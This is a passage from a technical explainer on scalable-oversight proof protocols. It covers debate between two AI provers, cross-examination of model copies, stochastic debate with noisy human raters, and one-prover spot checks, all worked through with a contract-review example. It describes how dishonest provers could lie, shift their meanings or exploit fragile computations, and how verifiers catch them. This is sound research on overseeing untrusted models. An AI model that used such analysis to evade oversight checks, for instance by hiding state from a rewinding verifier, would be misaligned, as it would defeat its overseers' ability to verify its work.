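| 1 | 1 to 8 | even, even | even after clause 4 | 5 to 8 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | even, even | even after clause 6 | 5 to 6 |
| 3 | 5 to 6 | even, even | odd after clause 5 | 6 |

A has now claimed that the count is odd before clause 6 and even after it. Both claims can be true only if clause 6 is unacceptable. The lawyer reads clause 6, finds it acceptable, and A loses. Under the misprinted rule, the second round would have been about clauses 1 to 4, where A's claim is true, and A would have won with a false answer.

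The proof follows the same pattern. If A's original claim is true and A always states the true middle configuration, both halves are true in every round, so the last step passes the check whichever halves B chooses. If A's claim is false, at least one half is false whatever A says about the middle, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. B finds a false half by running the computation from the start of the disputed stretch to the middle. The first half is false if the result differs from what A said, and otherwise the second half is false. B chooses that half, so the disputed claim is false in every round, and so is the single step at the end.

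B has to run *T*/2 steps in the first round, *T*/4 in the next, and so on, for a total of less than *T*. Each honest prover needs O(*T* log *T*) time, where O(·) ignores constant factors and the extra log *T* comes from keeping track of the machine's position. The verifier needs O(*S* log *T*) time to read one configuration per round, and at most one human query.

For 10,000 clauses, the debate takes about 14 rounds and one human query, compared with at least 3,334 human queries for one prover. B replaces the coin toss in Chang and colleagues' one-prover halving protocol. When A lies, an honest B always picks a false half.

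Halving is much older than these protocols, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as a standard technique in proofs about PSPACE. Irving and colleagues had used it to count prime numbers. A states how many primes there are up to *x* and up to *x*/2, B says which half of the range contains the lie, and they repeat this until the judge only has to test a single number. The newer result adds exactly how much work a verifier does when it consults human judgement. That work grows with *S*, compared with *S*² in the best known doubly-efficient proofs with one prover, by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum. Those proofs also rely on probabilistically checkable proofs, so they do not work with a black-box judge.

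Halving suits Task 2 because the clerk has almost nothing to read in each round. A more realistic check might need to store every defined term in the contract so far. The clerk would then have to read about 14 configurations, each many pages long.

### Naming one wrong step

The *cross-examination* protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues removes this cost and needs only one exchange:

1. A writes out the whole transcript.
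2. B names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and checks the step, using a human query if necessary. A wins if the step is correct.

In Task 2, A writes 10,000 rows. If B names row 6,318, the clerk reads A's count before and after clause 6,318, sends the clause to the lawyer, and checks that the count changed if and only if the lawyer rejected the clause. The clerk never looks at the other rows.

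If A's transcript is correct, every row passes the verifier's check and B has no wrong row to point to. If A's final answer is false, B runs the computation and compares its own transcript with A's. The transcripts end differently, so B can point to the first row where they differ. In A's transcript, that row is wrong but everything it depends on is correct, so the verifier's check fails and B wins.

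Both provers again need O(*T* log *T*) time. The verifier needs only O(*l* log *T*) time, where *l* is the length of a question to the lawyer. The amount of memory the computation uses no longer matters.

| | Halving | Naming one step |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges for 10,000 clauses | about 14 | 1 |
| What the clerk reads | a configuration in every round | the disputed step and the entries it depends on |
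| Verifier's time | O(*S* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) |
| Human queries | 1 | 1 |

### Why A must commit before B speaks

This protocol fails if A can wait to hear which row B disputes. In the eight-clause contract, where A falsely claims an even count, suppose the clerk only asks A for the counts before and after whichever clause B names. If B names clause 5, which is unacceptable, A can answer "even before, odd after". If B names clause 6, which is acceptable, A can answer "even before, even after". Either answer passes the clerk's check, but they contradict each other about the count after clause 5. Because A answers only after B has named a clause, A never has to produce a transcript that contains both answers.

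A written transcript prevents this, because A has already filled in every row when B speaks. The clerk can also prevent it by questioning separate copies of A, asking one for the count after clause 5 and another for the count after clause 6. Neither copy knows which clause B named or what the clerk asked the other. A copy asked for the count after clause 5 cannot tell whether the dispute is about clause 5 or clause 6, so it has to give the same answer in both cases. A's answers to all such questions therefore form a complete transcript that was settled before B spoke, even if nobody wrote it down.

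This is easy to arrange with language models but much harder with human debaters. A developer can run several copies of the same model, or ask one model again after deleting the earlier messages from its input.

The method nevertheless came from debates between people. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran physics debates at OpenAI in 2019 and report in *Writeup* that dishonest debaters often escaped by changing what their words meant. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. If the opponent denied this increase, the debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, whose displacement does increase. If the opponent denied that the water would spill, the debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice and the air together.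 An honest opponent had too few words to explain this to the judge.

Under cross-examination, the honest debater asks copies of the opponent from before the dispute whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copies answer consistently, the honest debater attacks whichever part of the argument is false under that meaning. If they don't, the honest debater shows the judge two conflicting answers. Barnes and colleagues admit that this may not cover every kind of evasion, such as refusing to accept the terms of any question. The problem doesn't arise in the theorem because its questions have precise answers, such as the count after clause 5.

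Copies of A become essential when a transcript is too long to write. Solutions to an NEXP problem may be exponentially long, so A could never send one to the verifier, but copies of A can still answer questions about individual entries. B names a place where the solution breaks a rule, and the verifier asks separate copies of A for the few entries involved. This cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

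### When A also proposes the solution

So far, both provers have known which computation they were arguing about. A client may instead ask for something not yet written, such as a contract that meets a list of requirements and contains only acceptable clauses. Prover A then has to write the draft as well as defend it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this with a version for NP problems whose solutions take many human judgements to check. A starts by sending a proposed solution, called a *witness*. The provers then use the cross-examination protocol on the computation that checks this witness. In the example, this computation would involve getting the lawyer's judgement on each clause of the draft and comparing the result with the client's requirements. A writes the transcript of this check, B names one wrong step, and the verifier checks that step with at most one human query.

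The proof needs only one extra observation. If a valid solution exists and A has it, the check succeeds and A wins as before. If no valid solution exists, the check fails for every witness A could send, so B wins by finding the false step in A's transcript.

The stated amount of work does not include finding the witness. By the theorem, an honest A can defend a valid witness efficiently once it has one, but finding one may be much harder. A loss for A therefore shows that this draft fails, but a better draft may still exist.

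A second limit of every doubly-efficient protocol here is that a person with enough time must be able to check the whole argument step by step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard such arguments as arguably the most important case for safety, because they include a model's long argument that its proposed plan will work. The protocols don't cover answers that a model reaches in a way no person could follow, even with unlimited time.

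### How many bits the verifier must read

The protocols above ask the lawyer one question, but the clerk also has to read what the provers send. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced a measure that counts this reading too. The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function *f*, written DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, across the input and the provers' messages, for the honest prover to be able to force the right verdict. The provers may write as much as they like and have unlimited computing power.

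Their main upper bound uses circuits. A circuit computes *f* through a network of *gates*, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. If a circuit for *f* has *m* gates, then

DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂ *m* + 3.

The proof uses the cross-examination protocol again. A writes down the output of every gate. B names a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs, or points out that the final output contradicts A's claim. The verifier reads B's message, which takes log₂ *m* bits, and then three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs. If A's claim is true, an honest A leaves no error for B to name. If the claim is false, either A's final output contradicts it or at least one gate's output does not follow from its inputs.

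For Task 2, take the lawyer's 10,000 verdicts as the input. One gate per clause is enough, with each gate combining the previous count with the next verdict. Naming one of 10,000 gates takes 14 bits, so the clerk reads 17 bits in all:

| What the clerk reads | Bits | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the disputed row | 14 | B |
| Count before and after the clause | 2 | A |
| Verdict on the clause | 1 | lawyer |

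This is why the number of bits can grow logarithmically while the number of human queries stays constant. A longer contract needs longer row numbers, which the clerk has to read, but the lawyer still judges one clause. A contract with a million clauses would need 20 bits for the row number and still only one verdict. The verdict has the fewest bits of any line in the table but takes the most time, because the lawyer has to read a whole clause to produce it.

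The new measure doesn't distinguish a bit of human judgement from any other bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions to a human would affect the total in general, but for Task 2 the effect is easy to see because each gate uses only one verdict.

No protocol could do much better than 17 bits. A verifier starts at one fixed place, and each bit it reads can send it to either of two next places. So a verifier that reads ℓ bits can reach at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1 different places across all possible debates. Since each of the 10,000 verdicts can change the answer to Task 2, the verifier must be able to reach all of them. With 13 bits it can reach only 8,191 places, so it needs at least 14. More generally, a function that depends on all *n* of its input bits needs at least log₂ *n*. A verifier that tosses coins and may err a third of the time still needs at least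 log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

Finding a function that needs many more bits than this would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. If some NP problem had a debate query complexity of at least log₂ *n* + 6, every circuit for it would need at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound Brown-Cohen and colleagues could cite for any explicit problem was about 5*n* gates.

Their main theorem is that the functions that need only O(log *n*) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with the help of a polynomially long *advice* string, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

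One direction starts from an ordinary debate for a PSPACE problem. The verifier would normally read the whole debate and run a polynomial-time computation to decide who won. Instead, A writes out that computation gate by gate, B names a wrong gate, and the verifier checks only that gate. Identifying a gate in a polynomial-size circuit takes O(log *n*) bits, so the verifier reads O(log *n*) bits.

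For the other direction, suppose a verifier reads at most *a* log₂ *n* bits, for some constant *a*. It can reach fewer than *nᵃ* places in total, so the provers can leave out every round that it never reads. A table of polynomial size can list everything the verifier might do and serve as the advice. A computer with polynomial memory can then work out who wins the shortened debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the result with an input of a million bits, which they say needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is too optimistic as a general figure, because O(log *n*) hides a constant factor. The formula gives about 23 bits if the circuit has a million gates, but about 63 if it has *n*³ gates. Even 63 bits is very little for a person to read, so the practical conclusion still holds.

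The verifier can also work with very little memory. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) gives a debate for problems in P in which the verifier uses a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses, whatever the length of the input. The verifier secretly picks one part of the prover's reports to check. If the verifier misses a lie, the opponent may abandon the round, which stops a dishonest prover from trapping the verifier in an endless computation.

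### Larger classes and an earlier model

Competing provers can also replace algebraic techniques for harder classes. The table compares what a polynomial-time verifier needs for ordinary computations with what it needs when the method must also work with any oracle. RE, in the last row, is the class of problems for which some program eventually confirms every yes answer, with no time limit.

| Class | Enough for ordinary computations | Enough with any oracle |
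|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One untrusted prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two cooperating provers who cannot communicate | Two competing provers, with separate copies of each available for questioning |
| RE | Two cooperating provers who share entangled quantum bits | Two competing provers who can point to entries in a table of unlimited size |

The RE row has no practical use, since no computer has unlimited memory. The other two rows show the drawback of working with a black-box judge. In the middle column, the verifier is safe even if all the provers lie. In the right-hand column, it is safe only if whichever prover has the true answer plays well enough to win. This is a much stronger assumption, and real models may fail to meet it, for instance when B cannot find the error in A's argument.

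A method that uses competing provers does not automatically work with an oracle. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied two competing provers in 1997, in a model where the verifier can keep secrets from them. As *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) recounts, they showed that one turn per prover is enough for PSPACE and that many turns are enough for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. By contrast, debate as Irving and colleagues defined it needs many rounds for PSPACE.

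But the EXP protocol depends on the same algebra as the one-prover theorem. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* traces it to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan's technique for turning logic into polynomials. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise describe the short protocols for PSPACE as algebraic and non-relativizing. *Class Description*, an entry in a catalogue of complexity classes, notes that Feige and Kilian's model stays within EXP for every oracle but is known to equal EXP only without one. If the verifier makes all its coin tosses public, the class shrinks to PSPACE. Feige and Kilian's verifier gains its extra power from secrets and polynomials, and a human judge cannot evaluate the polynomials. Questioning separate copies needs no polynomials and reaches all of NEXP, which includes EXP.

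## Proofs for noisy human judgements

Every protocol for fixed judgements ends with a lawyer reading one clause and giving the same answer any other lawyer would give. But real lawyers disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model a human query as the verifier asking a randomly chosen person for their judgement. Developers already treat ratings this way when they train language models on people's preferences between two responses. The oracle is then *stochastic*, which means that it answers yes to each question with some probability, and each query is an independent draw.

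This also changes what counts as the right answer to the whole task. The right answer is yes if the full computation, run with fresh human answers, outputs yes more than 2/3 of the time, and no if it outputs yes less than 1/3 of the time. In between, there is no right answer and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### What goes wrong when raters disagree

Suppose 60% of lawyers would accept clause 4,312 and 40% would reject it. A has to record the clause in the transcript as either acceptable or unacceptable. Whichever A writes, B can name that row, and the one lawyer the clerk asks will contradict A at least 40% of the time. B needs only one such clause among the 10,000 to have a good chance of beating an honest opponent.

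A panel solves the problem when every question has a clear majority. If at least 75% of lawyers agree about each clause, the clerk can ask 25 lawyers about the disputed clause and take the majority answer. The panel reaches the minority view less than 1% of the time, so its verdict is nearly as good as a fixed judgement, and the earlier protocols work with 25 human queries instead of one. But if lawyers split almost evenly on a clause, a panel would have to be impractically large to give a stable verdict.

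A could instead write down a probability for each clause, such as 0.6 for clause 4,312, but small errors add up. Suppose each clause has a 99.99% chance of approval each time a lawyer reads it. The chance that all 10,000 clauses pass is then 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. If A states 100% for every clause, each statement is off by only a hundredth of a percentage point, but together they imply that all the clauses are certain to pass. The clerk would have to show a given clause to about 30,000 lawyers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one rejection, which is three times as many human queries as it takes to check the whole contract once.

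### A limit on sensitivity

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by limiting how sensitive the computation may be. Write *M* for the computation, *O* for the real human judgements, and *O*′ for any other set of judgements. *M* is *K-Lipschitz* at *O* if, for every *O*′ and every input *x*,

|Pr[*M* with *O* outputs 1] − Pr[*M* with *O*′ outputs 1]| < *K* · *δ*,

where *δ* is the largest difference between *O* and *O*′ in the probability of a yes to any one question. If *K* is 5, for example, shifting the answer probabilities by up to one percentage point each moves the probability of the final output by less than five points. A computation with *T* steps can ask at most *T* questions, so *K* never has to be larger than about *T*.

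### The protocol

A claims that *M* outputs yes with probability at least 2/3, and B disputes this. Everyone knows *K*, which sets the precision of the debate through the number *d* = 150*K*, rounded up. The provers go through the transcript in order, and at each step *t*:

1. A states a probability *p̂*ₜ that the next entry is 1, given the entries so far.
2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's.
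3. They add the two numbers, subtract 1 if the sum is 1 or more, and call the result *z*ₜ.
4. The next entry is 1 if *z*ₜ is at most *p̂*ₜ, and 0 otherwise.
5. B may stop the run, and should do so if A's probability is wrong.

If B stops the run, the verifier polls raters on that one step and compares *p̂*ₜ with the share who say yes. A loses if the two differ by 1/(4*d*) or more, and wins otherwise. The verifier can check mechanical steps, such as updating a count, without raters. If B never stops the run, the verifier accepts the last entry as the answer.

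Neither prover can bias the random number as long as the other is honest. Suppose a dishonest A always supplies 0.3. B's number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and this remains true after adding 0.3 and wrapping around at 1. A could control the result, however, if it knew B's number in advance. If B had chosen 0.5, A could supply 0.6 to get 0.1, or 0.4 to get 0.9, and so choose the entry. The protocol prevents this by getting each number from a separate copy of the prover that has not seen the other number, which is another use of cross-examination.

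B sees the result of each draw before deciding whether to stop, so a dishonest B could let the run continue while the draws go its way and stop it when they don't. B gains very little by this, because stopping leads to a poll, which A wins at least 98% of the time if A's probability is accurate.

### A disputed study about caffeine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies:

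- Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
- Leave out any study with clear methodological flaws.
- Keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
- Combine the results with a standard statistical model, and look for reasons why the studies differ.

This plan is the computation *M*. The instruction about "clear" flaws requires human queries, because whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement. A carries out the plan and lists the evidence for each decision, such as the passages that justify including a study.

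At one point A leaves out a study and gives a probability of 3/4 that a rater would call it clearly flawed. B stops the run. The verifier then asks raters whether the study is clearly flawed, and A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4.

The poll decides only whether A has described the raters' disagreement correctly, not whether the study is flawed. If B had let the step pass, the random draw would have excluded the study with probability 3/4 and included it with probability 1/4, as if the researcher had asked one rater chosen at random. Two runs of the same meta-analysis can therefore include different studies. This is acceptable if the conclusion about caffeine is the same in more than two thirds of runs.

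### How the proof works

When an honest A defends a true claim, it estimates each probability by predicting raters' answers many times, enough for all *T* estimates to fall within 1/(8*d*) of the truth with probability at least 98%. This requires a very accurate model, which for *K* = 1 must predict the share of raters who would say yes to within about 0.08 percentage points.

If B lets the run finish, the entries come out exactly as they would if *M* had consulted a slightly altered group of raters, whose probabilities are the ones A stated. The altered probabilities differ from the real ones by less than 1/*d*. By the Lipschitz condition, the probability that *M* outputs yes changes by less than *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150. Allowing for a 2% chance of a bad estimate and a 2% chance of a misleading poll, A wins with probability at least

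(2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.63,

which is more than 3/5.

Now suppose that the claim is false and B is honest. B makes its own estimate at each step and stops the run if A's figure differs from it by 1/(2*d*) or more. If A's figure is off by at least 3/(4*d*), B almost certainly stops the run, and the poll then goes against A at least 98% of the time. Smaller lies may get past B, but they keep A's figures within 1/*d* of the truth, so the comparison with altered raters still applies. The probability that the verifier accepts the false claim is at most 2/5, which adds up as follows:

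| How a false claim can win | Probability, at most |
|---|---|
| The computation itself gives the wrong output | 1/3 |
| Small lies shift the output | 1/150 |
| A large lie escapes B or the poll | 1/25 |
| B stops a run by mistake when A was accurate | 1/50 |
| Total | 2/5 |

The honest side therefore wins at least 60% of the time in either case. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict raises this to about 99%. Each debate needs O(*K*²) human queries, and the honest provers need O(*K*²*T* log *T*) time.

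### The price of a constant

When *K* does not depend on *T*, the number of human queries is constant, meaning that it does not grow with the length of the work. It can still be enormous. For *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and the verifier's tolerance is 1/600. In the caffeine example, A would win only if between 74.83% and 75.17% of the raters called the study flawed. The protocol sets the size of the poll at 192*d*² log 100, and the proof uses natural logarithms, so the verifier needs

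192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

human queries about this one step. At five minutes each, they would take nearly 1.7 million hours. Carrying out *M* once with real raters takes at most *T* human queries and gives the right answer more than 2/3 of the time, so the protocol saves nothing unless *M* asks more than 19.9 million questions. Beyond that point the saving can be very large, since a computation with a trillion questions would need the same poll.

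These figures depend on the proof's constants, which are not optimized. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on polling error, gives the same guarantee with about 3.3 million human queries. Also lowering *d* from 150 to 20 reduces the number to about 59,000, still almost six times the number of clauses in the contract, and the honest side still wins at least 55% of the time. Large polls are hard to avoid because polling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people asked. Halving the tolerance therefore requires four times as many raters, which is also why the number of human queries grows with *K*².

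### Which computations are stable enough

*K* is lowest for computations in which small errors do not build up. If the clerk picks one clause at random and reports a lawyer's verdict on it, the probability of a yes is the average approval rate across all clauses. Raising every approval rate by one point raises the average by one point, so *K* is about 1.

Asking whether every clause passes is at the other extreme. Suppose lawyers are certain to approve each of *T* clauses, so the chance that all pass is 1. If each approval probability falls by a small amount *δ*, that chance becomes (1 − *δ*)ᵀ, or about 1 − *Tδ*. The output changes by about *T* times as much as each approval probability, so *K* is about *T*.

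A majority vote falls between the two. Suppose the question is whether most of the lawyers' answers about a long list of clauses are "acceptable", and each answer is "acceptable" 75% of the time. The outcome is almost certainly yes. To turn it into an almost certain no, the altered raters' approval rate must fall just below 50%, a shift of 0.25. The probability of a yes then changes by almost 1, so *K* is about 1/0.25 = 4. If raters are almost evenly divided, much smaller shifts can change the result, and *K* rises to about 0.8√*T*.

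| Question about 10,000 answers | *K* | Human queries with the printed constants |
|---|---|---|
| What is the verdict on one random clause? | about 1 | 19.9 million |
| Are most answers "acceptable", with a 75% rate? | about 4 | 318 million |
| The same, with raters almost evenly divided | about 80 | 127 billion |
| Does every clause pass, with near-certain answers? | about 10,000 | 2 quadrillion |

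The verifier's poll grows with *K*², while doing the computation directly takes at most *T* human queries, so the protocol saves queries on long work only if *K* grows more slowly than √*T*. For 10,000 clauses, √*T* is 100, but the constant is so large that none of the four rows saves queries at this length. The vote with a 75% rate would need the same 318 million human queries for a list of any length, so it would save queries on a list of a billion clauses. Even then, a clerk could settle the vote without provers by asking lawyers about 25 random clauses and going with the majority, which is right more than 99% of the time.

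Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a similar pattern in a debate with fixed judgements. In their example, a claim is true if most published papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose A says that 2/3 of the papers support a claim that is actually false. At least 1/6 of the papers must then be falsely listed as support, so B has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one by picking a random paper from A's list. If A instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false listing could make A wrong, and B may have to check all 50 to find it. Their protocol lets B win by showing that A's argument is this fragile. They defend this rule by arguing that people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy judgement at every step and fails if one of those judgements changes.

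### What this means for the contract

Both contract tasks have a *K* of about *T*, so the stochastic protocol gives no saving on either. With noisy lawyers, the tasks may not have useful answers. The right answer to Task 1 is yes only if lawyers reject the average clause less than about once in 25,000 readings. If they reject good clauses once in a hundred readings, the chance that all 10,000 pass is practically zero, and the right answer is no for every contract of this length.

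Task 2 is even more fragile. If lawyers split evenly on just one clause, the count of bad clauses is equally likely to be odd or even, whatever they think of the other 9,999. Even without such a clause, the task has a right answer only if lawyers depart from the usual verdict less than about once in 18,000 readings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same kind of odd-or-even question as an example of an unstable computation and call it "almost not meaningful". Chen and colleagues likewise argue that an output means little if changing a few human answers would change it.

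The client can get a useful answer by asking whether most lawyers would accept each clause, rather than whether 10,000 separate readings would all end in approval. If every clause has a clear majority, the clerk needs only the panel of 25 lawyers and the protocol for fixed judgements. The stochastic theorem is more useful for work like the meta-analysis, where people disagree about individual studies but small errors in estimating that disagreement have little effect on the conclusion.

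### When A also writes the plan

The stochastic protocol also covers tasks in which A proposes the solution. The researcher might ask only whether caffeine improves learning, and leave A to write the plan and justify each part. The plan and its justification are the witness. The provers then debate a computation *M* that uses human judgement both to check each part of the justification and to carry out the plan.

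The theorem requires that *M* accept some witness more than 2/3 of the time when the true answer is yes, and accept each witness less than 1/3 of the time when it is no. The 3/5 and 2/5 guarantees still hold, and the number of human queries is still O(*K*²).

### A machine-checked proof

Irving and colleagues at Google DeepMind also wrote a version of the proof in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. According to the project's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the checked theorem covers correctness, meaning that the honest side wins with the stated probability. It does not cover memory use, and it measures time only by the number of oracle queries.

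The checked protocol differs from the printed one in several ways. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) describes code in which B accepts or rejects A's probability before the random draw, whereas in the printed version B may stop the run afterwards. The draw is a fixed part of the Lean protocol, so the computer has not checked the argument that neither prover can bias a number they produce together. The documentation also defines the Lipschitz condition slightly differently, which makes the theorem a little stronger. The Lean version uses different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust over the printed ones, so anyone planning a real poll should recalculate its size from the code.

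The documentation and the paper both give completeness as 3/5. The documentation gives soundness as 3/5 and the paper gives it as 2/5, but these are equivalent. Irving explained, in reply to a reader, that both of the documentation's figures are probabilities of success. A verifier that accepts a false claim at most 2/5 of the time rejects it at least 3/5 of the time.

The Lean code also avoids a gap in the printed proof. In some computations, raters are asked the same question many times. A dishonest A could state a slightly high probability in some rounds and a slightly low one in others, all within the tolerance. The printed Lipschitz condition considers only altered raters whose probability of saying yes to a given question never changes, so *K* can be small even when A can manipulate the computation this way. In Irving's code, each player receives the whole record so far, which makes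 every round's question different, so *K* has to allow for probabilities that vary between rounds. The gap doesn't affect the majority vote or Task 1, because A does the most damage there by shifting every probability in the same direction.

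## How much the second prover adds

One prover fails on the contract because changing a single verdict can change the right answer. In work presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Chen and colleagues asked what one prover can do when this is not the case. They avoided debate because it assumes two evenly matched models, one of them truthful. They found that a single prover is enough when the task can tolerate a few wrong answers, or when the oracle has an algebraic structure that the verifier can exploit.

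### Spot checks on a committed list

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a client asks whether most of the 10,000 clauses are acceptable, and the lawyer would accept only 4,800. A prover who claims that most are acceptable has to misstate at least 201 verdicts, about 2% of the total. A client who has the lawyer check clauses at random will find one of these misstatements fairly quickly.

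In the simplest protocol of Chen and colleagues, the clerk does not even read the list of verdicts:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation, lists every question to the lawyer with its answer, and sends the clerk a short code computed from the list.
2. The prover convinces the clerk that it knows a list matching this code, and that the computation, given the answers on the list, would ask exactly those questions and output yes.
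3. The clerk picks 2/ε random positions. The prover reveals those entries, and the clerk checks that they match the code and sends each question to the lawyer. One wrong answer is enough for the clerk to reject.

The code comes from a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same string. The prover hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one string is left. When the prover later reveals an entry, it also sends the neighbouring hash at each step towards the final string, about 14 hashes for a list of 10,000 entries. The prover cannot alter an entry without changing the final string, which the clerk already has.

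Step 2 uses a succinct argument devised by Joe Kilian. The limits on one prover don't apply to this step because the lawyer isn't involved. The list supplies every answer, so the claim is about an ordinary computation.

If more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are false, the probability that all 2/ε checks miss them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. If at most a fraction ε are false, the claim is true, because a robust computation gives the same output with the listed answers as with the lawyer's real ones.

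For ε = 1%, the clerk makes 200 human queries, which take the lawyer about 17 hours. Reducing the chance of missing a lie to 1% takes 459 queries, or 38 hours. A contract with a million clauses would need the same number of queries.

A clerk with no prover could also settle a vote by sampling, but telling 51% approval from 49% with 99% confidence would take about 13,500 random verdicts. With a prover, the clerk needs only 459, because they only have to find one false entry instead of estimating a percentage.

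The clerk must keep the random positions secret until the prover has committed to the list. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) examines the case where the prover sends one finished proof with no further exchange. This works for robust computations with limited memory if the clerk holds a private key that hides which answers the clerk will check. If the check is instead a fixed public procedure with short public parameters, the number of oracle queries has to grow in proportion to the length of the work, even for a majority vote, because a cheating prover who knows which verdicts the checker will look up can lie about the others.

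The private version needs on the order of λ/ε oracle queries, where λ is a security parameter that cryptographers often set to 128. For ε = 1%, that is about 12,800 queries, more than the number of clauses in the contract, so an exchange of messages suits human judges better.

### When later questions depend on earlier answers

In a real review, the lawyer might first decide whether the word "supplier" covers subcontractors, and the questions about liability would depend on the answer. The definition of robustness allows for this. When an answer changes, Chen and colleagues recompute the questions that follow from it and count only the changed answers towards ε.

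The hash tree handles such questions without extra work, since the prover commits to one complete list and proves that its questions follow from its answers. But a cheater with unlimited computing power could find two lists with the same hash. To protect the clerk against this, Chen and colleagues replaced the hash tree with an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads a few entries of a long list and rejects if the list is far from every list that would support the claim.

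The clerk has to get those entries from the prover, who may lie about them. The lawyer can confirm that an answer is right for the question shown, but the clerk must also confirm that the computation would have produced that question. If the contract alone determines all the questions, working them out is an ordinary calculation that older one-prover methods can check.

When some questions depend on the answers to others, the prover has some room to cheat. With two levels of questions, the final output may be robust while the list of second-level questions is fragile, since one changed answer about "supplier" can change dozens of questions about liability. The prover could prepare several slightly different versions of the first-level answers and choose among them once it knows which entries the clerk wants to see.

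Checksums prevent this. Before the checks begin, the prover sends one checksum for each level, computed with an error-correcting code so that two different lists never share a checksum if both are close to the correct list. At most one list close to the correct one can therefore match each level's checksum, and the prover has to keep to it. The clerk works backwards from the last level, checking each time that the revealed questions follow from earlier answers and that those answers match their checksums. The first-level questions depend only on the contract, so the last check is an ordinary calculation.

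### What each protocol costs

In the table, ℓ is the number of oracle questions in the full computation, *n* is the length of the input, *D* is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, and *d* is the number of levels of questions. Õ(·) ignores logarithmic factors, and the formulas assume a fixed chance of error.

| Case | Secure against | Oracle queries | Verifier's time | Rounds |
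|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions known in advance | any cheater | O(1/ε) | Õ(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | Õ(*D*) |
| Robust, questions in *d* levels | any cheater | Õ(*d*/ε) | Õ(*d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*)) | Õ(*dD*) |
| Robust, with a hash tree | polynomial-time cheaters | O(1/ε) | Õ(1/ε + *n*) | O(1) |
| Low-degree oracle | polynomial-time cheaters | 1 | Õ(*n*) | Õ(1) |

Security against any cheater requires the clerk to read a lot. With ε fixed at 1%, the term εℓ grows in proportion to the length of the work, and the clerk's reading grows with it, but the lawyer's does not.

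The more efficient protocols depend on unproved cryptographic assumptions. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, doubt that scalable oversight should rely on such assumptions while AI is making them less certain. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard logical puzzles are to solve, and in turn give a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. Neither the refutation nor the attack would break hash functions.

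Their alternative relies on the prover being a program on a machine the verifier controls. The clerk saves a snapshot of the model after it has worked out its list, asks for one entry, restores the snapshot, and asks for another. This is in effect cross-examination with a single prover, because the restored model has no memory of the earlier question.

The clerk again needs O(1/ε) human queries. After the clerk reads the description of the computation once, its running time depends on ε and the lengths of the input and output, and hardly at all on the length of the work. The guarantee holds against a cheater with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the model can store information for itself somewhere the clerk does not restore.

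In Guan and colleagues' test of the method, the oracle was a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The largest computation queried it 67 million times. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries, with a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of accepting a false result. Under the sampling formula, 76 checks give that much certainty only if a dishonest prover would have to falsify about 30% of the answers. If it had to falsify only 1% (ε = 1%), the same certainty would take about 2,760 checks.

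### Oracles that are polynomials

The last row of the table applies to any task, but it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial that can be queried at any point of a finite field.

The prover constructs a polynomial *G* such that *G*(*i*) is question *i*, and a polynomial *F* such that *F*(*i*) is the answer to question *i*. It commits to both and proves, again with Kilian's method, that the computation outputs yes with these questions and answers. The clerk then picks a random point *u*, has the prover reveal *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*), and asks the oracle *O* a single question, *G*(*u*). The clerk accepts if the oracle answers *F*(*u*).

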